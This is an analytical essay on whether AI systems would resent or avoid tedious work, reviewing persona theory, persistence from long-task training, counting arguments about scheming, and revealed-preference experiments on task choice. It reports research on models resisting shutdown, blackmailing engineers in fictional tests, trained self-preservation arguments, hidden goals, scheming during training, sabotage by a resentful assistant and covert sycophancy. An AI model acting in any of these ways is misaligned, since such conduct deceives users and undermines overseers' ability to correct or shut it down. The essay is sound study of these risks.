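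Marks and colleagues apply their account to dull work. The Assistant might believe people have mistreated it, for instance by making it do menial labour without its consent. The model might then portray it as resentful, and a resentful Assistant might sabotage its developer's work. This could happen whether or not the Assistant is conscious. Training the Assistant to say it doesn't mind such work could backfire, because the model might infer that the Assistant does mind and is lying. Marks and colleagues would prefer to add training data with stories about AI characters who are comfortable with their role, and to avoid uses of AI that no plausible character would accept.

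This is a prediction about what could happen. In the experience of Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, doesn't express resentment toward the company, although it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product. Research they cite found that models represent the Assistant much as they represent helpful, professional people. Human writing includes bookkeepers who take pride in a tidy ledger as well as clerks who hate their jobs. Whether a model that processes invoices inherits the bookkeeper's pride or the clerk's discontent therefore depends on which character its training selects, and on whether a long, tedious session brings out a different one.

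The Assistant may also not be one consistent character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that later training assembles it from fragments of many speakers, so it may value things nobody intended. Some of the fragments come from stories about AI. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Its training probably never rewarded that goal, and Marks and colleagues think it came from fiction and commentary about dangerous AI. Heylighen said that a model would never suggest using human flesh, but he made an exception for this kind of text.

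*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested how imitation can teach self-preservation. The researchers trained models on text that argued against shutdown or replacement because it would waste accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished tasks. They then ran 36 scenarios in which another model talked with the trained one for up to eight turns, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. In one, the user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident. The trained model recommended keeping itself available, citing the troubleshooting experience it had built up. The judge gave this a score of 8, although the model neither refused nor deceived anyone. The researchers had chosen the text to produce this behaviour, so the result shows that models easily learn such arguments from examples, but not how often ordinary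 training teaches them.

Models without such special training have also resisted shutdown in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Anthropic hasn't seen this in real use. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the objection that apparent self-preservation may result from conflicting instructions, such as orders to finish a task and to allow a shutdown. A model could then resist shutdown in order to finish the task, without caring about surviving.

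One of Anthropic's experiments gives some reason to doubt that all of this belongs to the Assistant. The researchers wrote a message in the user's voice, saying that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks the model had to do. Heads meant a probability problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model complete it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the outcome the Assistant prefers, while the base model it came from was usually close to 50–50.

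The model was writing the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences had spread beyond the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues can explain this as a character's traits carrying over into other text, or as the underlying network having acquired its own preferences. In their example, the disliked task was also a crime, so it provides little evidence about whether the model would avoid dull work.

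### Learning persistence from long tasks

Reinforcement learning could produce motives that don't come from any human character. The networks that learned chess through self-play had no characters to imitate, and Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could give language models more opportunity to develop agency of this kind. They add that developers greatly increased such training in 2025 without making the persona account noticeably less useful.

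Drexler doubts that reward creates wants. He notes that a system trained to win a game isn't trained to want to play often, or at all. But training on long tasks also affects what the system does after a setback. Suppose each attempt to fix a program has a 20% chance of success, independently of earlier attempts, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if the program works. An agent that gives up after one failure succeeds 20% of the time. One that makes up to ten attempts succeeds with probability

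1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Training will strongly favour the second agent. A penalty of 0.01 per attempt hardly matters when another attempt is worth 0.2. The agent may then carry the habit into an impossible task and make ten useless attempts.

An invoice model trained this way would be unlikely to abandon a tedious pile of invoices. If anything made it discontented, it would probably be an interruption, such as the accounts manager telling it to stop with 300 invoices left. Developers could counter this by interrupting some training tasks and rewarding the model for stopping when asked.

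Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, measured how longer training examples affect persistence. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate a stronger model that was completing tasks by typing commands into a computer. All versions learned from the same records, but the researchers cut each record off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, which are short pieces of text. They then gave each version eight attempts at every task in a standard test:

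| Length of training examples | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from an error | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 78 | 61 | 24 |
| 8,000 tokens | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| 12,000 tokens | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| 16,000 tokens | 110 | 83 | 26 |

Models that saw only the early part of each record tended to stop too soon. Those shown 12,000 tokens recovered from more errors. The longest examples brought almost no further successes but lengthened the average successful run from 10.8 to 12.7 rounds of interaction, which Dang and colleagues interpret as over-persistence. The evidence for that interpretation is modest, since a longer run may include useful checking. The experiment shows that training can change how long an agent keeps going. Because the models learned by imitation, it doesn't show whether reward would have the same effect, and it didn't test whether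 the agents resisted being stopped.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that researchers at Palisade, an organisation that has tested whether models resist shutdown, suggest that resistance may partly come from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by training one copy of a model on short tasks and another on long tasks, with the same total amount of training, and then interrupting each copy halfway through a job. If the copy trained on long tasks resisted more, that would support the hypothesis.

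Persistence has already caused problems for developers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and used internally. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. A model could cause such problems without any drive to survive, just by continuing to look for a way around each obstacle.

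### Who has to prove what

Drexler argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof. They have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, while he has to show only that at least one design stays bounded and under human direction.

This counts against the popular prediction that any highly intelligent machine would be discontented with limited goals, since a single contented one would disprove it. But many people who worry about AI make the weaker claim that developers will probably build some dangerous agents. The existence of a safe design doesn't refute that, because developers could still build unsafe ones.

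Drexler also says that foundational survival drives don't emerge by default from current machine learning. This is more than claiming that systems without those drives can exist. It generalises about the systems developers train, so he needs evidence about those systems, just as his opponents do.

Suppose 30 companies build powerful agents and each has a 97% chance of choosing a bounded design, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 do so is

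0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

These numbers are invented, and companies that copy one another wouldn't choose independently. Still, even when nearly everyone prefers one design, there can be a good chance that someone chooses another.

Some people have reasons to give AI lasting drives. *Artificial Id* (2026) proposes giving agents a separate, adaptable drive that lasts across tasks and influences whether they continue, stop or change course. It argues for a persistent drive, though not specifically a drive to survive, in defensive cybersecurity and in machines that have to keep working through breakdowns and attacks, where people can't easily divide the work into separate jobs. Drexler, by contrast, thinks a lasting self with drives for its own preservation isn't even useful for performing tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that some people might deliberately give an AI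 a goal of self-preservation because they would be happy to see it replace humanity, and that others might do so with good intentions, wanting a more human-like companion.

Drexler's best answer is that bounded systems could help people manage the dangerous ones. Boudry similarly expects that "docile and fully domesticated" AIs will have to hunt down feral ones. One badly designed agent among thousands of well-designed ones might then do limited harm. How much harm it does depends on how capable the dangerous agents are, how soon people notice them and how many systems are ready to respond, and a proof that safe designs exist doesn't establish any of these.

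## What the range of possible minds can and cannot show

When people asked Yudkowsky in 2008 what AIs would be like, he replied that they were treating AIs as a natural group, like humans, when the term "AI" covers almost every possible mind except ours. He compared the term to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

### A small dot on a large map

The idea of a space of possible minds is older than this argument. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces it to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Yudkowsky pictures the space as a map on which each point is a design for a mind. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ much in how their brains are built. A larger region around the dot holds minds that are more intelligent than ours but still recognisably people, and a region around that holds everything such people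 might grow into. The rest of the map includes AIs stranger than any of these.

He then considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are up to

2^1,000,000,000,000

of them. A claim about all these minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. He therefore advises people not to say that all minds do something, or that none do.

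The claim that every highly intelligent machine would get bored with invoices is false if even one such machine could be designed without boredom, just as Drexler's argument requires only one bounded design. Schmidhuber's agents, which do get bored, are a counterexample to the claim that no machine ever would.

A general claim about minds can hold for every possible mind, however many there are, if there is a reason for it. For example, no mind that fits into a trillion bits can memorise the results of two trillion coin flips, however well it is designed. People who think boredom is unavoidable need a reason like that. The best candidate is that every capable agent has to explore, but that isn't enough, because an agent can explore purely as a means to another goal, without getting bored.

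Yudkowsky also pointed out that two AIs could be less alike than a person and a petunia, which share some molecular machinery, while the AIs might share nothing. One of his readers objected that every English document contains the word "the", which doesn't make *Hamlet* resemble a restaurant menu. The objection is a good one, because two minds can be made of completely different parts and still find the same things dull. A language model shares no cells with us, but it might resemble us in this way because it learned from what people wrote.

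### Why a probability needs more than a count

Boredom could be rare across the range of possible minds Yudkowsky describes and still be common among the machines people build. Similarly, towns and cities cover a few per cent of the Earth's land, but more than half of all people live in them.

To say how probable boredom is, we need a measure, a rule that gives each set of possible minds its share of a total probability of 1. Carlsmith (2023) accepts in a footnote to *Scheming AIs* that the space of goals seems to be infinite and needs "an actual measure rather than a 'count'". Counting minds doesn't work because anyone can turn one program that gets bored into endlessly many by adding lines of code that do nothing, and can do the same with a program that never gets bored.

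People who have no measure often fall back on the principle of indifference, which tells them to treat possibilities as equally likely if they have no reason to favour one. The trouble is that the answer depends on how they list the possibilities:

| How someone divides up the possible final goals | Probability of a satiable goal |
|---|---|
| Satiable; insatiable | 1/2 |
| Satiable; endless resources; endless novelty; endless status | 1/4 |
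| A set number of invoices; a high score on one task; a cube on a desk; one red car; insatiable | 4/5 |
| The four satiable goals above; the three insatiable ones above | 4/7 |

The table adds no evidence about AI between the first row and the last. The second row also gives a one-in-four chance that a machine will want endless novelty, based only on the choice of headings.

Mathematicians have known about this problem since the nineteenth century. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses the example of Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Someone draws a random chord, a straight line that joins two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

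- If we pick both ends of the chord at random, the answer is 1/3. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The chord is longer only if its other end lands on the opposite third of the circle.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to be in the half of the radius nearer the centre.
- If we pick a random point inside the circle as the middle of the chord, the answer is 1/4. The point has to fall within a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

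Each method is random, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. A "random superintelligence" is likewise undefined until someone specifies how to choose it. Tarsney does specify the random process assumed in the theorems about power, but nobody builds AI systems by that process.

A reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* objected that almost any sensible measure would give human-friendly goals a tiny share of the possibilities, unless someone deliberately built a preference for them into the measure. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that produces legs again and again. A taste for variety might likewise be very common among the minds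 that companies train, even if it is very rare among possible minds.

### From possible to likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates three claims that people confuse when they discuss Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. For the invoice system, the three would be:

- A highly intelligent system could want nothing but sorted invoices.
- There is a substantial chance that a system people build will want something its makers would regret.
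- A system's intelligence tells us almost nothing about its goals, so those goals will almost certainly be strange, as most possible goals are.

Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support the first claim. The other two are predictions, which need evidence about how people build AI. The post's author ran two small polls to find out which claim people had in mind. In one, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples were very small and the wording clearly affected the answers, but people who use the term don't seem to agree on what it means.

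The post also lists ways intelligence and goals could be related in practice. Nearly all developers want an AI whose goals people can live with. If such an AI is about as easy to build as any other kind, most AIs will be like that, even if other kinds are possible. Or a truly alien mind might be so hard to design from scratch that developers copy human brains instead. Bostrom himself suggested that simple goals such as making paperclips would be easier to build, which also implies that some goals are more likely than others. The post doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

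A system that revises its own goals is even harder to predict. Häggström describes such a system as moving through the space of goals, and asks where it could stop. If the orthogonality thesis holds for these systems, it could settle on almost any goal. If the strongest form of moral realism is true, it could settle only on the one correct goal. There could also be a moderate number of goals it could settle on, in which case the goal that training produced would influence which one it reached. Knowing the size of the space wouldn't help anyone predict which goal the system would settle on.

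### The dispute over counting arguments

AI safety researchers have argued about this mostly in connection with scheming. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it get something else it wants later. It resembles the theorem-proving system that sorts invoices in return for computing time, except that it hides what it wants.

Carlsmith illustrates the counting argument with a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins. To score well without scheming, the model has to want gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, because each of these could give it a reason to behave well for now. More goals are open to a schemer than to a non-schemer that scores well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

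Carlsmith calls this the strict version and doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select any of the models that score well. For example, a man who lives near ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Carlsmith also borrows the example of a car. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories build cars all the time.

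He adds some made-up numbers. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of training can rule out half of the remaining goals. Then 100 steps are enough to cancel the schemers' advantage, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps.

Carlsmith does find one version persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without a strong reason to think training will avoid them, he gives the possibility substantial weight. He admits the argument is "unprincipled and informal".

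Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay on the blog AI Optimists. They used the same reasoning to "prove" something false. Imagine training a network to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. If the network sees 992 of the questions in training, the number of functions that answer all of those correctly is

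19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

because such a function can give any answer at all to the other questions. Only one answer in 19,999 is right each time. The share of these functions that would get even half of the new questions right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Counting therefore predicts that the network will memorise its training questions and fail on new ones, but real networks learn to add.

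Tom Goldstein and colleagues made networks that fail in this way by rewarding them for doing badly on questions outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Many had weights close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%, but ordinary training had not ended up at any of them.

Belrose and Pope conclude that spreading probability evenly over possible goals is a mistake, and they put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

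Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the paper counted functions when it should have counted programs, since many different programs can compute the same function. In a toy version of his reply, every program is 20 bits long. A program that memorises needs 15 bits for its training examples and has 5 left for its answers to everything else, so there are 2⁵ = 32 such programs. A program that encodes the general rule needs only 5 bits for it, and the other 15 can be anything, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of these. By this count, learning the rule is about a thousand times more likely than memorising.

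So counting can predict that networks will generalise, provided we count the right things. It is less clear whether counting also predicts scheming. One participant argued that it does, because instructions that leave the goal open are shorter than instructions that specify helpfulness, and shorter instructions leave more bits free. Belrose doubted that reasoning about abstract programs carries over to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that it would be better to count settings of a network's weights, but thought researchers didn't understand these well enough to do it.

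Researchers have made some progress in measuring sets of possible network weights. *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?* (2022) examines what share, by volume, of the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly do badly on new data. This share shrinks exponentially towards zero as the training data grow, under a further assumption about how it varies between training sets. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the probability that randomly chosen starting weights give a network that behaves almost exactly like a particular trained one, and applies the method to a small language model, Pythia 31M. These are proper measures, but training doesn't pick weights at random, and nobody has measured the volume of weights that give networks that would get bored.

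Carlsmith instead replied that training avoids networks that memorise, a very numerous kind of bad network, but this doesn't establish that it avoids schemers. If Bob goes golfing in a city with a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses, we learn that he likes golf, but not much about where he will have dinner. Carlsmith would like to see evidence that whatever makes networks generalise also works against scheming.

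One agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that researchers fixed this by moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels. Astronomically many odd goals would also have fitted those levels, but the agent learned to go for the coin. Nobody could have predicted either the original mistake or the repair by counting goals, because both depended on where the coin was during training.

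Belrose and Pope also say that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want. Another reader objected that deep learning has no such bias. Developers notice when a network generalises badly, change the training data and try again. That works well when mistakes are easy to see, as they are with coins and sums, but a developer can't correct a motive that makes no difference until after training.

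The essay convincingly criticizes the strict argument but doesn't justify its 0.1% estimate, because refuting one reason to expect something doesn't make it improbable. Belrose and Pope also offer some evidence of their own, such as networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but they cover it briefly and leave the details for a later post.

### Confident claims about fun

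In their answer about the titanium cubes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that caring about fun isn't an intrinsic property of all possible minds, and that it is also "vanishingly unlikely to be how AI works". The range of possible minds supports the first claim. The second is about the AIs that people will actually build, so the size of that range can't support it.

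One could argue that human fun is complicated. If it had ten separate ingredients, and an AI had an independent 50% chance of acquiring each, the chance of acquiring all ten would be 1 in 1,024. But a language model wouldn't acquire them independently, because people write about all of them together. If a model had a 30% chance of learning the whole pattern from human writing, its chance of acquiring all ten would be at least 30%. Both percentages are invented, and the estimate depends almost entirely on which description of training is more accurate.

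Some evidence suggests that models pick up human patterns together. Marks and colleagues report that AI assistants often appear to express frustration when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. Appearing frustrated is very different from caring about fun, but this finding makes "vanishingly unlikely" hard to defend for models that learn from human text. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that current methods will produce AIs with very alien preferences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the broader complaint that they support this prediction with an analogy to evolution and don't offer a theory that data could refute.

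The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a better case that AIs will be unlike animals. In *The space of minds*, he also describes animal intelligence as a single point in a large space, but he attributes its position to natural selection in a dangerous and very social world. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), he says that training by imitating humans starts from a different point, and that developers could make the results more animal-like over time. His argument is based on how people train the systems, and it doesn't establish whether imitating humans would make them prone to boredom.

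Predictions that AI will be easy to satisfy need the same kind of support. Mallen's prediction in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* has some, because it rests on signs of reward-seeking in existing models rather than on a count of satiable goals. This evidence could turn out to be wrong or not apply to later models. By contrast, someone who says that a superintelligence would obviously outgrow limited goals has usually generalised from clever people, whose minds cover only a small part of the range of possible minds.

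A person can also decline to give a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends other ways of expressing uncertainty where there is little empirical evidence. A reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* thought declining couldn't work, and proposed a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and costs one cent if it doesn't. Turning it down seems absurd, and accepting it implies some probability. The post's author agreed to take bets at very good odds but not at close to even odds. That position is workable, because someone who put the probability of a satiable goal anywhere from 1/4 to 4/5 could refuse to bet at even odds and still accept a bet that wins $10 or loses $1, which is worthwhile at any probability above 1/11.

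### What a prediction has to state

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* predicts AI motives by considering how training selects them, rather than by surveying the range of possible minds. It predicts that an AI will have motives that make it behave in ways that cause training to reinforce those motives. Several motives can fit this description equally well, including wanting a high score and wanting almost anything in the long term. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the approach leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its motives.

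Anyone who predicts that an AI will be bored or content with its work therefore has to specify at least four things:

- Architecture: whether the system has one explicit goal or many learned tendencies, and whether it remembers earlier work.
- Training: what data the system learned from and what its developers rewarded. A curiosity reward, a library of novels and a year of accounting tasks could each produce different motives.
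- Deployment: how long the system works at a stretch, what else it can do, and what happens if it stops.
- The class of systems: all possible minds, all models trained by current methods, or one company's product.

The last item includes how to count the members of the class. Suppose that one model out of ten gets restless during long jobs, but it is the cheapest and handles 80% of the world's invoices. Then only 10% of models are restless, but restless systems process 80% of invoices. Both figures are correct, and which one is relevant depends on the question.

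A prediction that meets these conditions might concern language models that developers trained on human writing and then rewarded for finishing office tasks. Each model would get 500 similar invoices in a single session, and could keep notes and switch to a different job at any time. The prediction would be that most of the models switch before they finish. This may well be false, but an experiment could show that. Deleting the notes after every invoice would test a different prediction.

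Even if the models did switch, the experiment wouldn't show why. *From personas to intentions* recommends examining a model's internal activity and setting up situations in which its possible motives conflict. For example, experimenters could tell the models that only finishing the invoices earns a high score. A model that had switched because it expected a better score elsewhere should now stay, while one that wanted variety for its own sake might still leave.

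## Which tasks current models choose

To find out whether a model would abandon invoices for another task, researchers have to offer it the alternative and make it do whichever it picks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *AI Revealed Preferences*, with 20 language models from ten providers. Each model read two tasks, wrote A or B on the first line of its reply and then started on the task it had picked. The models ranged in capability from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

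Wang and colleagues treat these choices as revealed preferences. They define a preference as a stable tendency to choose one kind of task over another, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Ten conversions or twenty

In the first experiment, the two options were versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. The mechanical tasks were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and converting numbers to Roman numerals. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, writing one-sentence metaphors for abstractions such as regret, and inventing joke expansions of acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA.

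The smallest choice was between a list of 5 items and a list of 10, and the largest was between 80 and 160. Metaphors take more words each, so their lists ran from 1 or 2 items up to 16 or 32. Each model made 30 choices at each of five sizes, or 150 for each kind of task and 900 altogether.

A model might choose the shorter list simply because it prefers short answers. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues compared each model's choices on mechanical tasks with its choices on creative tasks of similar length. For each model and kind of task, they fitted a curve:

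P(chooses shorter list) = σ(a + b · log₂ T)

T is the average number of tokens the model needs for the shorter list, including any reasoning it writes first. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and a and b are fitted to the model's choices. With a = −7 and b = 1, for example, the model picks the shorter list half the time when that list takes 128 tokens and 88% of the time when it takes 512.

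They then took the average height of each curve over the range of lengths the model had produced, leaving out the shortest and longest tenths. In the example, the average between 128 and 512 tokens is about 0.72. The measure of tedium aversion is

gap = average for mechanical tasks − average for creative tasks

If the same model chose between creative lists at random, its average for them would be 0.5 and its gap would be 0.22. A model that always took the shorter list, whatever the task, would have a gap of 0.

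### The link with capability

The models usually chose the shorter list more often when the work was mechanical, and this gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which their models scored from 12 to 57. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, capability and the gap correlated at r = 0.83 (p = 0.01).

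Among the nine models that don't reason first, the correlation between capability and the gap was r = 0.58 (p = 0.10). If the two were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in ten. When the researchers used only the ranked order of these nine models, the correlation fell to 0.28. The other two models had adaptive reasoning, and two are too few to show a trend.

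The strength of the link also depends on the measure of capability. For the reasoning models, the correlation was 0.80 with a coding index but only 0.50 with a version of LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes. With nine models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.50, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in six. All the alternative measures gave positive correlations, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size.

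The gap also grew differently in the two groups. More capable reasoning models chose shorter mechanical lists and longer creative ones, while more capable non-reasoning models mainly changed the length of their mechanical lists.

These results fit the popular prediction that more intelligent machines have less patience with dull work. But more capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers trained them differently, so comparing finished models can't show that capability causes the trend. Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does.

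### Why a model might take the shorter list

A model can choose the shorter of two dull tasks and still be willing to do dull work, just as a clerk can choose to sort 20 invoices rather than 40 and do it cheerfully and well. The prompt told the models to complete one of the lists and gave them no option to do something else.

The models also chose before doing any of the work. Theories of boredom mostly explain why people lose interest during a task, but this experiment measured something closer to reluctance to start a long one.

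Another possible explanation is that the models were avoiding mistakes. A temperature conversion has one right answer, which anyone can check, but there is no single correct metaphor for regret. The prompt also told the models to give only the results, without any working. If a model gets each conversion right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect list is

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45 for 80 items and 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.20 for 160

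A model rewarded in training only for completely correct answers might learn to prefer short lists of checkable items, even if it didn't dislike repetition.

This explanation does not easily account for why the gap grew with capability. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, so they should have less reason to avoid the longer list. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance of a perfect list falls only from 92% for the shorter list to 85% for the longer one. The explanation could still be right if stronger models are better at anticipating mistakes or have had more training on tasks with checkable answers.

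Researchers could separate the two explanations with a dull task that is almost impossible to get wrong and a creative task with a strict check. The dull task could be writing down either 80 or 160 random numbers, and the creative task could be writing metaphors of exactly eleven words. A model that dislikes tedium should prefer the shorter list of numbers, while one that avoids errors should be more wary of the metaphors.

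Wang and colleagues argue that developers didn't train this aversion on purpose, because many customers want AI to do tedious work and training often rewards models for doing it. A deliberate cause does seem unlikely, but a model rewarded for completing the list it receives hasn't learned which list to choose when it can have either. Its choice may then depend on other habits, including those it learned from human writing.

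Wang and colleagues had no access to base models, so their study can't show whether human writing is the source. They also didn't test people. Human volunteers might have shown a much larger gap, which would mean the models are unusually tolerant of drudgery, or no gap, if they found 160 crossword clues as tiresome as 160 conversions.

A later paper, *Social Priors* (2026), comes closer to testing refusal. It uses the same kind of choice with 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, but also lets the model opt out and sets the value of opting out at zero. A model might value writing a short story at 2 and converting a batch of temperatures at 0.5. It would then prefer to write the story, but would still rather convert the temperatures than opt out. A negative value for the conversions would be much better evidence of discontent than a preference for the shorter batch.

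### Questions about fungi

In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues had models choose which of two questions to answer. The researchers selected 180 questions from the website Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement. They also added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let models write freely, then had another model invent a question that could have prompted each piece. For example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a casually worded question about what made fungi so special.

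Each model chose one question from each of 900 pairs. Nearly every model chose leisure questions most often, followed by requests to explain a concept and troubleshooting requests. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgements or recommendations of products or services.

Wang and colleagues report these preferences as Elo scores, a system best known for ranking chess players. If one option scores d points more than another, the model picks it with probability

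P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The most-liked and least-liked categories were typically more than 600 points apart. With a gap of 600 points, the model picks its favourite about 97% of the time.

The "leisure" tasks were less of an escape from work than the name suggests. The models still answered a question that someone might really ask, and the question about fungi would fit quite well among the requests to explain a concept. The leisure questions were also designed to draw out the kind of text the models already produced when left alone, so a model may choose them because that kind of answer is familiar.

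Models also seem to avoid questions whose answers could go badly. In a wider set of 514 questions, they strongly avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points, so a model would choose such a question over a similar one with a harmless answer only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing the user by choosing a different question to answer. The models avoided obscene questions even more strongly.

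A general wish to avoid bad outcomes could therefore partly explain both the preference for leisure questions and the tedium result. But it doesn't explain why models liked troubleshooting, where the user soon finds out if the answer is wrong, or why they preferred questions from people who sounded distressed.

### Jobs and estate agents

For the third experiment, Wang and colleagues used GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks published by OpenAI. They took 20 tasks from each of nine economic sectors and had each model choose between tasks in 720 pairs. The model then began the task it had picked, and the researchers stopped it after 300 tokens to save money. The model had no information about this limit when it chose.

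Professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest. Real estate ranked lowest, and retail, finance and insurance also scored below average. Health care and manufacturing were near the middle. The models agreed less about job sectors than about categories of question. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for categories.

Each sector contains both interesting and dull work, so this is not a ranking of jobs by how interesting they are. The tasks also differed in many other ways. For example, some had reference files that the model would get only later. Despite an instruction to disregard this, a model might still prefer a task it could start at once.

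The order of the options also strongly influenced some models' choices. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever job came first by 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1 between otherwise equally attractive jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 points. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and corrected for the effect, so it shouldn't distort the rankings much. But if a firm simply asked Llama which of two jobs it preferred, the answer would mostly reflect the order in which the firm listed them.

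### What models do with free time

Wang and colleagues also had each of the 20 models write 20 pieces on any topic and in any style. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 336 of the 400 pieces (84%) "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19) and "lyrical" (17). Memory was the most common subject, followed by attention, and other pieces were about silence, stillness or imperfection.

An invitation to write about anything is itself a writing task, and a thoughtful essay is a conventional response to it, so this result may not show that a model would rather reflect on silence than process invoices. The models behaved differently when the researchers gave them a command line and web access and told them they had free time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Some of the weaker models had trouble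 with the tools and stopped early.

More capable models called more tools and covered more topics in these sessions, which were limited to ten turns. This is some evidence that models have inclinations even before someone gives them a task. But "do whatever you'd like" is also an instruction, and a model trained to be helpful may respond by trying to do something worth showing. The models also had no other work to do, so the sessions can't show whether a model would neglect an assigned task for something it preferred.

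The command line also matters for dull work. In the tedium test, a model had to write out every converted temperature itself. With a command line, it could write a short program and convert 160 temperatures almost as easily as 80. The invoice system might also write a program for the repetitive part of its job, leaving only the unusual bills to work through itself.

### More definite preferences

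In earlier studies, researchers mostly asked models what they would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two outcomes to models and asked which was better. According to Wang and colleagues, the outcomes included a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak, and the answers had no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

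Wang and colleagues found much the same when models had to act on their choices. They measured inconsistency by how often a model's choices formed a circle, such as choosing fungi over ethics, ethics over shopping advice, and shopping advice over fungi. On the Quora questions, more capable models tended to have fewer such circles (a correlation of −0.67). They also tended to have stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51).

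The evidence is weaker for the GDPval job tasks. Without the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation between capability and circles was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. The more capable models may have looked more consistent on these tasks mainly because the order of the options affected their choices less. Wang and colleagues also cite another study of revealed preferences from 2026 that found only moderate consistency.

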